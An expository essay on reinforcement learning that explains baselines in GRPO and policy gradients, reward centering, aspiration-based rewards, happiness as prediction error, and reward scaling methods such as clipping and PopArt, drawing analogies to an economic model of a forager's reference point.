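Engineers now use baselines on a large scale to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model is given a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It receives a reward only at the end, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of an answer is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

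The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns V with a second network called a critic. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the critic is typically as large as the language model itself and is known to be unstable to train. *Learning Without Critics?* lists four models that PPO usually keeps in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, the critic and a reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, the language model writes G answers to the same prompt, and their mean reward is the baseline for each of them.

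If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and the difference from the mean is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The original GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, a separate step with its own effects. If all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt produces no update from the reward.

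The group mean appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, because each answer contributes an eighth of its own baseline. A *leave-one-out* baseline avoids this by averaging only the other answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates it to work by Kool, van Hoof and Welling in 2019. In the example, one of the other 7 answers is correct when the answer being scored is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857. A wrong answer's advantage is 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.286. These are the earlier numbers multiplied by 8/7. Han and Hu show that, for a group of G answers, the group-mean advantage is always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, a factor that an engineer can absorb into the learning step size. The group mean therefore makes the updates too small on average but doesn't change their direction.

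*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies the resulting gradient as a U-statistic, an average over all subsets of a fixed size, in this case pairs of answers. The leave-one-out estimate is proportional to the average, over all pairs, of the difference in reward times the difference in score. In the group of 8, 12 of the 28 pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, and only these contribute to the estimate.

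A small group gives a rough baseline. If the model solves a prompt a quarter of the time, the mean reward of 7 other answers has a standard error of about 0.16 around the true value of 0.25. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* criticizes GRPO for this noise and for needing several answers per prompt at every step. However, by Han and Hu's variance formulas, using a group of 8 instead of the exact mean raises the gradient's variance by only about one-seventh, provided that reward and squared score are unrelated and the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

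Reward and squared score are probably not unrelated in language models. Han and Hu point out that longer answers have larger squared scores, and that length is correlated with reward in practice, so even the exact mean may be far from the best baseline. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, and correct answers have four times the squared score of wrong ones. Then the best baseline b\* is 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57, more than twice the mean. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same weighted average for language models.

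A better estimate of V can also help. *Shrinking the Variance* uses a baseline that is slightly biased but less noisy overall. The baseline's bias does not bias the gradient, and the paper reports that the gradient's variance fell significantly. This result comes from the paper that proposes the baseline, and a less noisy gradient does not guarantee a better trained model.

Baselines can change the average update, as well as reduce noise, when the answers come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. This happens often, because large systems generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the policy may have changed in the meantime. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Engineers clip extreme ratios to a narrow range, and the weighted scores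 then no longer average zero.

Suppose a coin toss decides each outing at the fork, while the policy in training takes the path 90% of the time. The ratios are 1.8 for the path and 0.2 for the bush. If the engineer clips them to 1.2 and 0.8, the average weighted score is ½ × 1.2 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.30. Without a baseline, the average update is −0.45, which moves the policy away from the path. With a baseline of 3.25, it is +0.525, which correctly moves the policy toward the path. Han and Hu show that if one ratio applies to the whole answer, subtracting the group mean keeps the average update the same when a constant is added to every reward. If each token has its own clipped ratio, the group mean generally leaves a bias, and the program must also subtract the average weighted score at each token.

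### How well baselines match reference points

Habituation has the most literal counterpart. Williams describes a baseline built from the rewards of earlier trials:

b_t = κ r_{t−1} + (1 − κ) b_{t−1}, with κ above 0 and at most 1.

With κ = 1, the baseline is the previous reward, as the forager's threshold in Rayo and Becker's simplest case is its previous harvest. With a smaller κ, the baseline is a weighted average of past rewards, with weights κ, κ(1 − κ), κ(1 − κ)² and so on, which add up to 1. Rayo and Becker's formula for slower habits gives the same average if the influence of past conditions fades at that rate. But the learner's rewards also rise because its policy improves, whereas the forager already chooses well, so only its conditions drift.

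Comparing an answer's reward with the group mean corresponds to comparing a forager's harvest with its neighbours' harvests. The difficulty of the prompt corresponds to the drought, because it affects all 8 answers and doesn't indicate which is better. If a drought or glut with a standard deviation of 5 affected every harvest at the fork, it would add ½² × 5² = 6.25 to the variance of the coin-tossing forager's estimate. Subtracting the average harvest of a large group of neighbours would remove this added variance, as it does in Rayo and Becker's model. The factor (G − 1)/G also applies to foragers, because one that counts itself in the average of a group of 8 raises its own threshold by an eighth of a unit with each extra unit it gathers.

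The group baseline differs from the neighbours' harvests in Rayo and Becker's model in three ways. First, the drought in the model strikes after the forager has chosen, so the neighbours' harvests provide information that the forager could not have had before. A prompt is visible from the start, so a good critic could predict its difficulty, and the group mean is a substitute for that critic that takes less computation. Second, a drought lowers every harvest by the same amount, while the difficulty of a prompt changes the spread of rewards as well as their average, since a nearly impossible problem yields almost all zeros. Third, the group baseline has no equivalent of the negative weight on neighbours' *past* harvests, because an answer does not persist from one prompt to the next.

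Rayo and Becker's reference point is the harvest an agent can expect, given what it knows about its conditions, if it takes the best action, whereas V(s) is the return it can expect from state s if it follows its present policy. For the coin-tossing forager, V(fork) = 3.25, while the best action is worth 4.5. If the baseline were 4.5, trips along the path would produce no update on average, and all of the average change in w would come from trips to the bush. The estimated slope would still be right on average, but its variance would be 0.39 higher. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a baseline for language models that is closer to Rayo and Becker's, the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

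Broadly, the forager's threshold and the learner's baseline serve the same purpose, which is to help an agent that has trouble telling a good action from a slightly worse one. A forager with perfect discrimination would choose equally well wherever its threshold was set, and a learner that could average over unlimited outings would find the same gradient with any baseline.

The learner and the forager in the model have trouble telling close options apart for different reasons. The learner has too few samples, and four times as many outings would halve the error in its estimate. The forager already knows the odds, so more outings would not help it.

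A baseline also works differently from the moving threshold in Rayo and Becker's model. The threshold helps their forager by placing the steep part of a bounded happiness curve where it must choose between similar options. A baseline is only subtracted, which requires neither bounds nor a curve. If happiness is linear in the outcome, shifting it by a constant doesn't change the difference between any two actions.

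The version of the happiness model with a quadratic penalty for departing from the neutral level V₀ is closer to policy-gradient learning with a baseline. Happiness in this version can be written as V₀ + y − b, where y is the harvest. The choice of b does not change how strongly expected happiness responds to better actions, just as a baseline does not change the average update. It affects only the expected penalty, ½E[(y − b)²], which is lowest when b is the expected harvest. The baseline likewise affects only the variance, through E[g²(R − b)²], which is lowest when b is the expected return, provided the squared score g² is unrelated to the return R. The algebra is nearly the same, but the penalty represents damage to the body, while the variance measures error in an estimate.

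Because the word "score" applies to both models, it is easy to match happiness with the wrong factor in the policy gradient. In the costly-happiness model, the best departure from V₀ is f_φ/f, the score of the *harvest's* density, which measures how much more likely a given harvest becomes when efficiency φ rises. In a policy gradient, g is the score of the *action*, which measures how much more likely an action becomes when the policy's parameter rises. Happiness corresponds to the other factor, R − b. With normal noise, f_φ/f has the same form as R − b. With the sharply peaked noise that turns happiness into a step, the two forms differ, because the policy gradient still uses R − b.

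The confusion is even easier to make with Williams's normal distribution, because the score for its centre μ is proportional to y − μ, where y is now the point that the program chose to try. This expression has the same form as a surprise about a harvest, but it measures only how unusual the action was. The factor R − b measures how good the action's result was compared with the baseline b.

The subtraction also affects incentives differently in the two settings. Rayo and Becker have to rule out a forager that gathers less today to lower tomorrow's threshold, so they assume either that the forager is unaware of its habits or that its threshold depends on the conditions it faced and not on how well it chose. Policy-gradient learning needs no such assumption. Its objective J is still based on the raw reward, so no policy can raise J by keeping its own baseline low.

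## Subtracting a reference level from the reward itself

A policy-gradient program subtracts its baseline only when it computes an update, so the agent still maximizes the raw reward. Other programs subtract a reference level from the reward before the agent learns from it, so the agent maximizes the difference. Subtracting from the reward is closer to an evolved reference point, such as the one in Rayo and Becker's model, where a forager's happiness depends on whether its harvest reaches a threshold. However, it can change which policy is best.

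### When a constant changes the best choice

The simplest reference level is a constant. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the value of every state under every policy. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, every value rises by 100. All policies gain equally, so their ranking does not change.

If the task can end, the effect of subtracting a constant depends on how long the agent keeps going. Suppose an agent can stay for ten steps at 0.2 a step or leave at once for a single reward of 1, without discounting. Staying is worth 2 and leaving 1. If the engineer subtracts 0.15 from every reward, staying is worth 0.5 and leaving 0.85, so the agent leaves. Any deduction above about 0.11 has this effect, because it applies ten times if the agent stays and only once if it leaves. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, describe a maze in which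 every step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Subtracting the average reward turns every reward into zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a class of additions that never change the best policy, known as *potential-based shaping*. The engineer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is zero once the task is over. The reward for moving from s to s′ then includes the extra term

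F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition without this form changes the best policy in some task.

This method can make a deduction of 0.15 a step safe. The potential is set to 0.15 for each step the agent could still stay, so it starts at 1.5. Staying then loses 0.15 a step, while leaving at once loses all 1.5. Staying is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth −0.5, so the gap between them is still 1. In a task that never ends, a constant potential of c/(1 − γ) produces a deduction of c at every step, which is why the deduction is harmless there.

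Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a limited agent may not find that policy. If the forager's extra reward of 3 for reaching the orchard came from a potential of 3 there, it would lose 3 when the outing ended. A forager that plans two steps ahead would see that the gain and loss cancel, so it would no longer be misled into visiting a poor orchard. One that looks only one step ahead would see just the gain, and would still go to the orchard whether or not the fruit was worth the trip.

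A constant also affects learning in a task that never ends, because the agent has to start from some guess. *Q-learning*, a common algorithm, keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. After each step it corrects one entry by a fraction of the prediction error, using the highest entry for the next state as that state's value. A learner that receives r − c and starts with zeros throughout its table behaves the same way as one that receives r and starts with c/(1 − γ) throughout. Their tables always differ by c/(1 − γ), so their prediction errors are identical, and given the same random draws they take the same actions. Subtracting a constant from the reward is equivalent to raising every initial guess. Engineers call a high starting guess *optimistic initialization*. It encourages exploration, because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than expected and the untried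 actions still look good. Naik and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and colleagues from 2022 in which subtracting a suitable constant helped even in some tasks that end.

### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues subtract the average reward, which the program estimates as it goes along:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(r − R̄), with β between 0 and 1.

*Reward centering* replaces the reward r in the prediction error with r − R̄, where R̄ is the running average of the reward. Williams used this average as a baseline, and Rayo and Becker's slower habits can produce it.

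Subtracting the average reward helps because it makes the values that the agent has to learn smaller. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C, visited in a cycle. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is a common offset of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which doesn't affect any choice. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An agent that has to learn the offset separately for each action can easily make errors larger than the differences in value between actions.

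Their main test was a queueing task. Each arriving job carries a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent accepts or rejects it depending on how many servers are free. They ran Q-learning with and without centering for 80,000 steps, 50 times at each setting. The table gives the typical size of the learned values near the end of training.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
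| Without centering | 4.8 | 26.6 | 268 | 1,434 |
| With centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Centering matched or improved on the ordinary learner's performance at every discount factor and prevented the deterioration that the ordinary learner showed as γ approached 1. The table's values at 0.9 and 0.99 imply an average reward of about 2.7, so the offset at 0.999 should be about 2,700. The ordinary learner had apparently learned only half of that offset when training stopped, which may explain the deterioration.

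Naik and colleagues also added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queueing task. The ordinary learner behaved very differently across the five versions, while the centered learner behaved much the same, as we would expect from the equivalence with starting guesses. With γ = 0.9, adding 8 to every reward has the same effect as starting every guess at −80, so any action the agent has tried looks better than one it has not.

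They found similar patterns in three other tasks, where the learner estimated its values with an adjustable formula instead of a table. In two of these tasks, the formula was a neural network. In a preliminary test, centering slightly improved PPO, the policy-gradient method with a critic, on all six simulated robots. They ran each version only ten times and left a careful study for future work.

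A plain running average of the reward can be wrong for an agent that follows one policy while learning about another. In a task with seven states in a row, the policy being learned about averaged a reward of 0.25 per step, but the policy the agent followed averaged about 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves every value off by 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 25 at γ = 0.99. Naik and colleagues therefore adjust R̄ by a fraction of the prediction error, which brought the estimate much closer to 0.25.

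Centering and baselines have different effects, even when both use a running average. Subtraction removes the offset from the advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), but the critic still has to learn the offset first. Centering removes it from the reward, so the critic doesn't have to learn it. The critic's problem is similar to the one in Rayo and Becker's model, where large differences in conditions make small differences between actions hard to see. Centering and the model's reference level share a purpose, and the moving average can even follow the same formula. But the learner has to estimate its values, as it does with baselines, while the forager already knows them.

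### Aspirations and expectations as part of the reward

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked directly whether habituation and comparison could help an agent learn. They gave Q-learners the reward

w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s,a)) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the reward from the task, Q(s,a) is the agent's current estimate for the action it took, and ρ is a fixed *aspiration level*. The second term represents habituation, because the estimate rises as an action keeps paying off. The third represents comparison with a standard, although no other agents were present and the experimenters supplied ρ themselves.

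This is an optimal reward problem, with total task reward as the designer's objective. Dubey and colleagues searched 1,330 combinations of the three weights, each between 0 and 1, along with values of ρ. They also tuned the learning rate and the frequency of random actions for every reward function, so that poor tuning would not distort the comparison. All guesses started at zero, and γ was 0.99.

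The agents moved around a grid with walls and one square of food worth 1. Some squares held poison worth −1, and others were traps that were hard to leave. The table shows the average total task reward over 100 grids for the best agent of each kind.

| Task | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid, agent may stay at the food (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
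| 7×7 grid, agent moved to a random square after eating (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7 grid, food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13×13 grid, agent moved to a random square after eating (12,500 steps) | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Subtracting a reference level ρ helps an agent find food in the last square of a four-square corridor. With ρ = 0.95, the agent receives −0.95 in an empty square, so that square's value drops below zero after one visit. The next square still has its initial value of zero, so the agent moves on and soon reaches the food, where it receives +0.05. An agent that learns from the task reward alone gives every empty square a value of zero, visited or not, and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

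Subtracting a reference level looks like optimistic initialization. Dubey and colleagues tested this possibility in their supplement and concluded that comparison cannot be reduced to it, but for some of their agents that is hard to reconcile with the algebra. If an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, learns only from r − ρ, and faces a task that never ends, it behaves exactly like an agent that learns from r and starts every estimate at ρ/(1 − γ). With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that starting estimate is 90. An optimistic start at any other level would give different behaviour, and the equivalence also fails if ρ changes during the agent's life or if the habituation term is present.

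In the first two tasks, the best aspiration level, ρ, was close to the agent's average reward. It was 0.9 for the agent that could stay at the food, which earned 2,097/2,500 ≈ 0.84 a step, and 0.05 for the agent that had to keep finding its way back, which earned about 0.06 a step. The search came close to reward centering without being designed to, although it tried only widely spaced values of ρ.

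The habituation term does more than shift the reward, because Q(s,a) differs between states. When learning settles down, the agent's estimates satisfy

(1 + w₂) Q(s,a) = E[(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ + γ max Q(s′,a′)].

Dividing by 1 + w₂ shows that the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂), so a strong habit of this kind makes it more short-sighted. With w₂ = 0.6, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.62. This rarely matters in a grid with a single source of food, where there is no nearer reward to tempt the agent. At the forager's fork, with γ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1, the lower discount factor would cut the value of the path from 4.5 to 2.25, compared with 2 for the bush, ignoring a factor common to both.

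Both terms helped when the food moved. An agent that stays at the food and learns from the task reward comes to value that square at up to 100. Once the food has gone, the agent gets a reward of 0 there, and the value falls by at most 1% at each step. With ρ = 0.95 the corresponding value is only 5, and each visit without food earns −0.95, so the agent soon leaves. How quickly it leaves depends on how far the food square's value is above the values of the alternatives. An agent that learned from the task reward but started with every value estimate at 95 would also value the food at 100, and would leave just as quickly.

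Adding habituation raised the total in this task from 2,669 to 2,846. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference is about twice its standard error. Dubey and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same 100 grids they used to evaluate them. The evidence for this extra gain is therefore much weaker than the evidence that comparison helps.

In the larger grid, agents that relied on comparison alone developed what Dubey and colleagues call an aversion to food. They studied it in a simpler version, where the agent always returned to its starting area after eating. The agent visited the starting squares so often that their values became very negative, which lowered the value of eating because eating sent the agent back there. From the square next to the food, one agent took three steps to reach it instead of one. The habituation term limits how negative these values can become.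 Without it, the value of a region with no food can fall towards −100w₃ρ, where w₃ is the weight on comparison. With w₂ = 0.6, the limit is about −1.6w₃ρ.

The aversion fades with further learning, because a constant deduction doesn't change the best policy in this task. In the corridor, with ρ deliberately set too high, the agent chose wrongly at steps 60 and 80 but had recovered by step 100. Dubey and colleagues also report that lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life worked better than adding habituation. But they print the same mean (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for both agents, so at least one of the results is probably a misprint.

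They then tested agents on *bandits*, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. The best of ten arms paid 1 on average, and the others paid between −1 and 0.9. Over 5,000 choices, agents learning from the task reward collected 4,384, agents with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 collected 4,649, and agents whose aspiration level rose in stages to 3.5 collected 4,796. UCB, an established rule with mathematically proven performance guarantees, collected the most, 4,876. It adds to each arm's estimated payoff a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that arm more often.

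When all ten arms gave nearly the same reward, comparison made almost no difference to the totals, which were 4,792 for the task reward, 4,786 for a fixed aspiration level and 4,791 for a changing one. With ρ = 3.5, however, the agent's own reward averaged about −2.5 per choice. Dubey and colleagues liken this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options become dissatisfied without choosing any better.

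A fixed aspiration level helped when the payoffs changed once, halfway through, but hurt when they drifted constantly. In that case the agent collected a total of 30,880, compared with 32,220 using the task reward alone. An aspiration level that rose by 0.005 at every step did best, with 34,609. It had climbed from 1.5 to about 26.5 by the end of the run, so the agent's own reward kept falling while it collected more from the task.

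### Limited perception or faster learning

Selection might favour relative rewards because they help an agent that cannot tell similar options apart, as in Rayo and Becker's model, or because they help an agent that has not yet found the good options, as in the simulations. Dubey and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary, and argue that selection could have favoured relative rewards for their effect on learning, regardless of the agent's constraints.

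The two explanations are compatible, but "regardless of the agent's constraints" is too strong. The simulated agents explore in a limited way, starting with value estimates of zero and otherwise relying on random actions. UCB explores better, and it beat the aspiration levels in the stationary bandit without changing the reward. This fits the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues that an unlimited agent would never need a reward different from the designer's objective. A more defensible claim is that limits on learning could have favoured relative rewards even in an agent with perfect discrimination.

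The explanations also make different predictions about where the reference point should be and whether experienced agents still need it. An agent that chooses well reaches Rayo and Becker's threshold about half the time. In the stationary bandit, the best aspiration level was 3.5, although the best arm's average reward was only 1. An aspiration level that is out of reach is useful because it keeps the agent trying other arms. Once an agent has learned its surroundings, it gains nothing further from exploring unless they change, whereas a forager with poor discrimination needs its threshold for as long as it lives.

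The simulations are least informative about peer comparison. Rayo and Becker derive it from shocks that hit a whole group, which make the neighbours' harvests informative. Dubey and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn its aspiration level from its peers, but they simulated no peers and list this as a limitation. Their third term and Rayo and Becker's peer threshold are therefore a resemblance in this report's sense, because both subtract a standard but to solve different problems.

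### Happiness and mood as prediction errors

Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's own reward as its momentary happiness and find that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy. This is hard to interpret because subtracting a constant from the reward can have the same effect on behavior as raising the agent's starting guesses. An agent that learns from r − 0.9 takes the same actions as one that learns from r and starts every guess at 90, but the first receives a negative reward on every empty square, while the second receives one only from poison.

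Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reject reward as a measure of happiness for a similar reason. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing essential about a task, so it should not make an agent happy. They instead propose the prediction error, calculated from the agent's own estimates of value. (Their full definition uses the agent's whole history in place of the state.) Multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the sign of happiness once the agent has relearned its values. By this measure, the agent that learns from r − 0.9 and the agent that starts at 90 are equally disappointed by every empty square.

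Daswani and Leike divide happiness into payout and good news. Payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. Good news is the change in how much future reward it expects. A passenger who receives a free drink just as the engines fail has a good payout and very bad news, and is unhappy overall.

An agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, because only luck surprises it, and luck averages out. Daswani and Leike connect this with the way people return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. The forager in Rayo and Becker's model shows the same pattern. In the version where happiness is linear in the surprise, a forager that expects to act well departs from the neutral level by exactly the payout term.

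An agent that knows the best policy but does not follow it is unhappy on average. Suppose the forager knows that the fork is worth 4.5 under the best policy but still chooses by tossing a coin. The path brings an average error of 0 and the bush an error of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so the forager's average happiness is −1.25. A Q-learner that has finished learning but still takes random actions is also unhappy on average, for the same reason.

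The definition has had only a weak test against human data. Daswani and Leike used a smartphone experiment by Rutledge and colleagues in which people chose between sure amounts and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Averaged across 17,658 people, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56 for a model based on prediction errors and 0.59 for one based on accumulated reward. The expected reward in the experiment was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions, and Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

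The economists Kimball and Willis (2023) reach a related view without using reinforcement learning. In *Utility and Happiness*, they define utility by what people choose and happiness by how they feel. They propose that happiness has a short-lived part, elation, which responds to news about lifetime utility, and a longer-lasting part, baseline mood. Elation corresponds closely to a prediction error. Daswani and Leike's definition has no counterpart to baseline mood, and they admit that it does not explain why people differ in their usual level of happiness.

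Other models treat mood as a running average of prediction errors. According to Dubey and colleagues, mood in these models indicates whether the environment is getting better or worse. Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed in 2022 that mood integrates the advantage of recent actions. The two proposals are closely related because the average prediction error after an action equals its advantage once the values are right. Suppose the coin-tossing forager starts taking the path every day. At first each outing brings an average error of 4.5 − 3.25 = 1.25, and its mood improves. As V(fork) rises to 4.5, the errors come to average zero and the good mood fades, although the forager still does better than before.

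In all these accounts except that of Dubey and colleagues, happiness or mood is separate from what the agent maximizes. This matters because an agent can make its prediction errors positive by expecting too little. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent that fixes every estimate below the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever will be happy at every step but have no basis for choosing sensibly.

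### Lowering one's own reference point

An agent could also lower its expectations by performing badly on purpose. Rayo and Becker work out when this would pay for a forager that knows its reference point depends on its own past harvests. Let α_s be the weight of a harvest s periods later, and let the forager value happiness s periods ahead at β^s times present happiness. If it gathers slightly less today, it loses some happiness now but lowers its later thresholds. The gain exceeds the loss if and only if

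Σ β^s α_s > 1.

If the threshold is the previous harvest, the sum is β, which is below 1 for a forager that discounts the future at all, so the trick isn't worthwhile. The same holds for any positive weights that add up to 1 or less.

This condition covers only small reductions. With a step function, a forager can lose no more than the happiness it would have had today, so a large sacrifice can be worthwhile when a small one is not. Suppose the threshold gives the last two harvests a weight of 0.5 each, and β = 0.95. The discounted weights sum to about 0.93, so a small reduction is not worthwhile. But suppose luck is standard normal and the forager takes the worst action, which yields one unit less than the best. Its chance of being happy today drops from 0.50 to 0.16. Its threshold is half a unit lower in each of the next two periods, which raises its chance of being happy by 0.19 each time.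 After discounting, the gain is about 0.355, slightly more than the loss of 0.341.

The incentive disappears if the threshold follows the conditions the forager faced, because wasting a good day then does not lower the threshold. Rayo and Becker's other assumption is that the forager is unaware of its habits. They support it with psychological findings that people underestimate how far they will adapt.

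Subtracting a running average from the reward has a milder effect. Suppose an agent in a never-ending task maximizes the discounted sum of r − R̄, and plans with full knowledge of how its rewards will raise R̄. An extra unit of reward today raises every later average a little, and the total cost of this, after discounting, is γβ/(1 − γ + γβ), where β is now the step size of the running average. What remains of the unit is

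(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γβ).

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1 this is about 0.09. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the agent still ranks its policies correctly and gains nothing by holding back. But the differences in value between policies are only about a tenth as large, which would matter to an agent that has trouble telling similar options apart. In practice, reward-centered Q-learning does not plan this way, because its estimates don't include the effect of today's reward on tomorrow's R̄.

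A policy-gradient baseline creates no such incentive, even when it depends on the agent's own past. Suppose the forager's baseline is its previous return. If it goes to the bush today, tomorrow's baseline will be 2 instead of an average of 4.5, so tomorrow's difference R − b will be larger by 2.5 on average. But the program multiplies that difference by the score of tomorrow's action, which averages zero, so the lower baseline does not change the update on average, and today's action receives no credit for it. If the engineer instead subtracted yesterday's harvest from the reward and treated the days as one continuous task, today's action would receive that credit, because a smaller harvest today would raise tomorrow's reward, which counts towards the return for today's action.

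## Reward scaling and limited discrimination

Subtracting a reference level shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it cannot help when outcomes differ greatly in size. Researchers test reinforcement learning programs on Atari video games, where winning a rally in Pong is worth 1 point and eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Rayo and Becker's forager has a similar difficulty because its happiness has limited range and precision.

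A computer stores 1,600 as easily as 1, but the size of rewards can make learning difficult. After each prediction error, the program changes its parameters in proportion to the error and to a step size that the engineer sets in advance. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain why reward size matters even more in a neural network. Doubling the rewards eventually doubles both the errors and the weights in the network's last layer. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they become four times as large. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained one program on the raw scores of 57 Atari games, the typical size of an update differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even without the most extreme 5% of games, so no single step size suits them all.

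### Clipping the reward

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, combined Q-learning with a neural network and used the same step size for every Atari game. They made this possible by clipping each reward to the range from −1 to 1. Atari scores change by whole points, so a clipped reward is 1 for any gain, −1 for any loss and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gains each time.

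Clipping rewards changes how the agent plays. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent with clipped rewards values ghosts no more than pellets, while an agent that learns from the true scores hunts ghosts and does better. In Time Pilot, the agent with true scores learns to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent shoots at anything that moves, and this safer strategy earns more in the long run. One reason may be that both agents use a discount factor of 0.99 and so look only about a dozen seconds ahead. In terms of the optimal reward problem, the designer's objective is the score, but a short-sighted agent can score higher with a reward that ignores how many points each event earns.

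Clipping resembles Rayo and Becker's step function because both reduce an outcome to better or worse than some level. But the clipping level stays at zero no matter how well the agent plays, while the forager's threshold changes with its expected harvest. The step function also uses the whole range of happiness for the comparison the forager has to make. Clipping keeps the updates small, but it gives a ghost and a pellet the same reward, which makes such options harder to tell apart.

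### Rescaling without changing the task

*PopArt*, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues propose, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of its learning targets, where a target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The network learns to output (target − μ)/σ, and the program converts an output n back into a value:

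Q = σn + μ

Suppose that μ = 5 and σ = 5, and the network outputs 0.4 for some action, which means a value of 7. The agent then finds a much larger prize elsewhere, and the running figures jump to μ′ = 10 and σ′ = 20. The same output would now mean 18, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. PopArt prevents this by changing the network's last layer at the same moment. If w stands for that layer's weights and b for its constant term, the new ones are

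w′ = σw/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

The output becomes −0.15, which still represents 7. In a test where a network learned to read binary numbers up to 1,023, van Hasselt and colleagues inserted the number 65,535 once every thousand examples. Without the correction to the last layer, each large number led to large errors on the small ones. PopArt, which includes the correction, avoided most of these errors.

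The running statistics also limit the size of the signal. If each new target has weight β in these statistics, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. Like the forager, the network thus learns from a bounded signal, but the program can always recover the original units.

On the Atari games, PopArt reduced the spread in update sizes from a factor of more than a million to less than a hundred. It did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points and the mean difference was 34, so a few large gains account for most of the average improvement.

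PopArt helps much more when one network learns many games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single policy on all 57 games and kept a separate μ and σ for each. Without this, games with large or frequent rewards dominate the shared network's training. The table gives the median score on the same human scale.

| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
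|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

A version with separate value estimates for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than the original agent. This suggests that the gain did not come from the separate estimates alone, even though they make the network larger.

An agent that learns a single task may need less reward scaling, because its optimizer already adjusts for scale. Adam, a widely used rule for updating networks, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the usual size of that update. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Adam seems to neutralize many differences in scale when an agent has only one set of value estimates. An attempt to test this without Adam was uninformative, because agents trained with plain gradient descent played about as badly as random ones.

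Many PPO implementations use a simpler method, dividing each reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted return, usually without subtracting the mean. Omitting the subtraction is sensible because subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends, whereas dividing by a positive constant cannot. The divisor changes during training, however, so the same reward may count for more at one stage than at the next.

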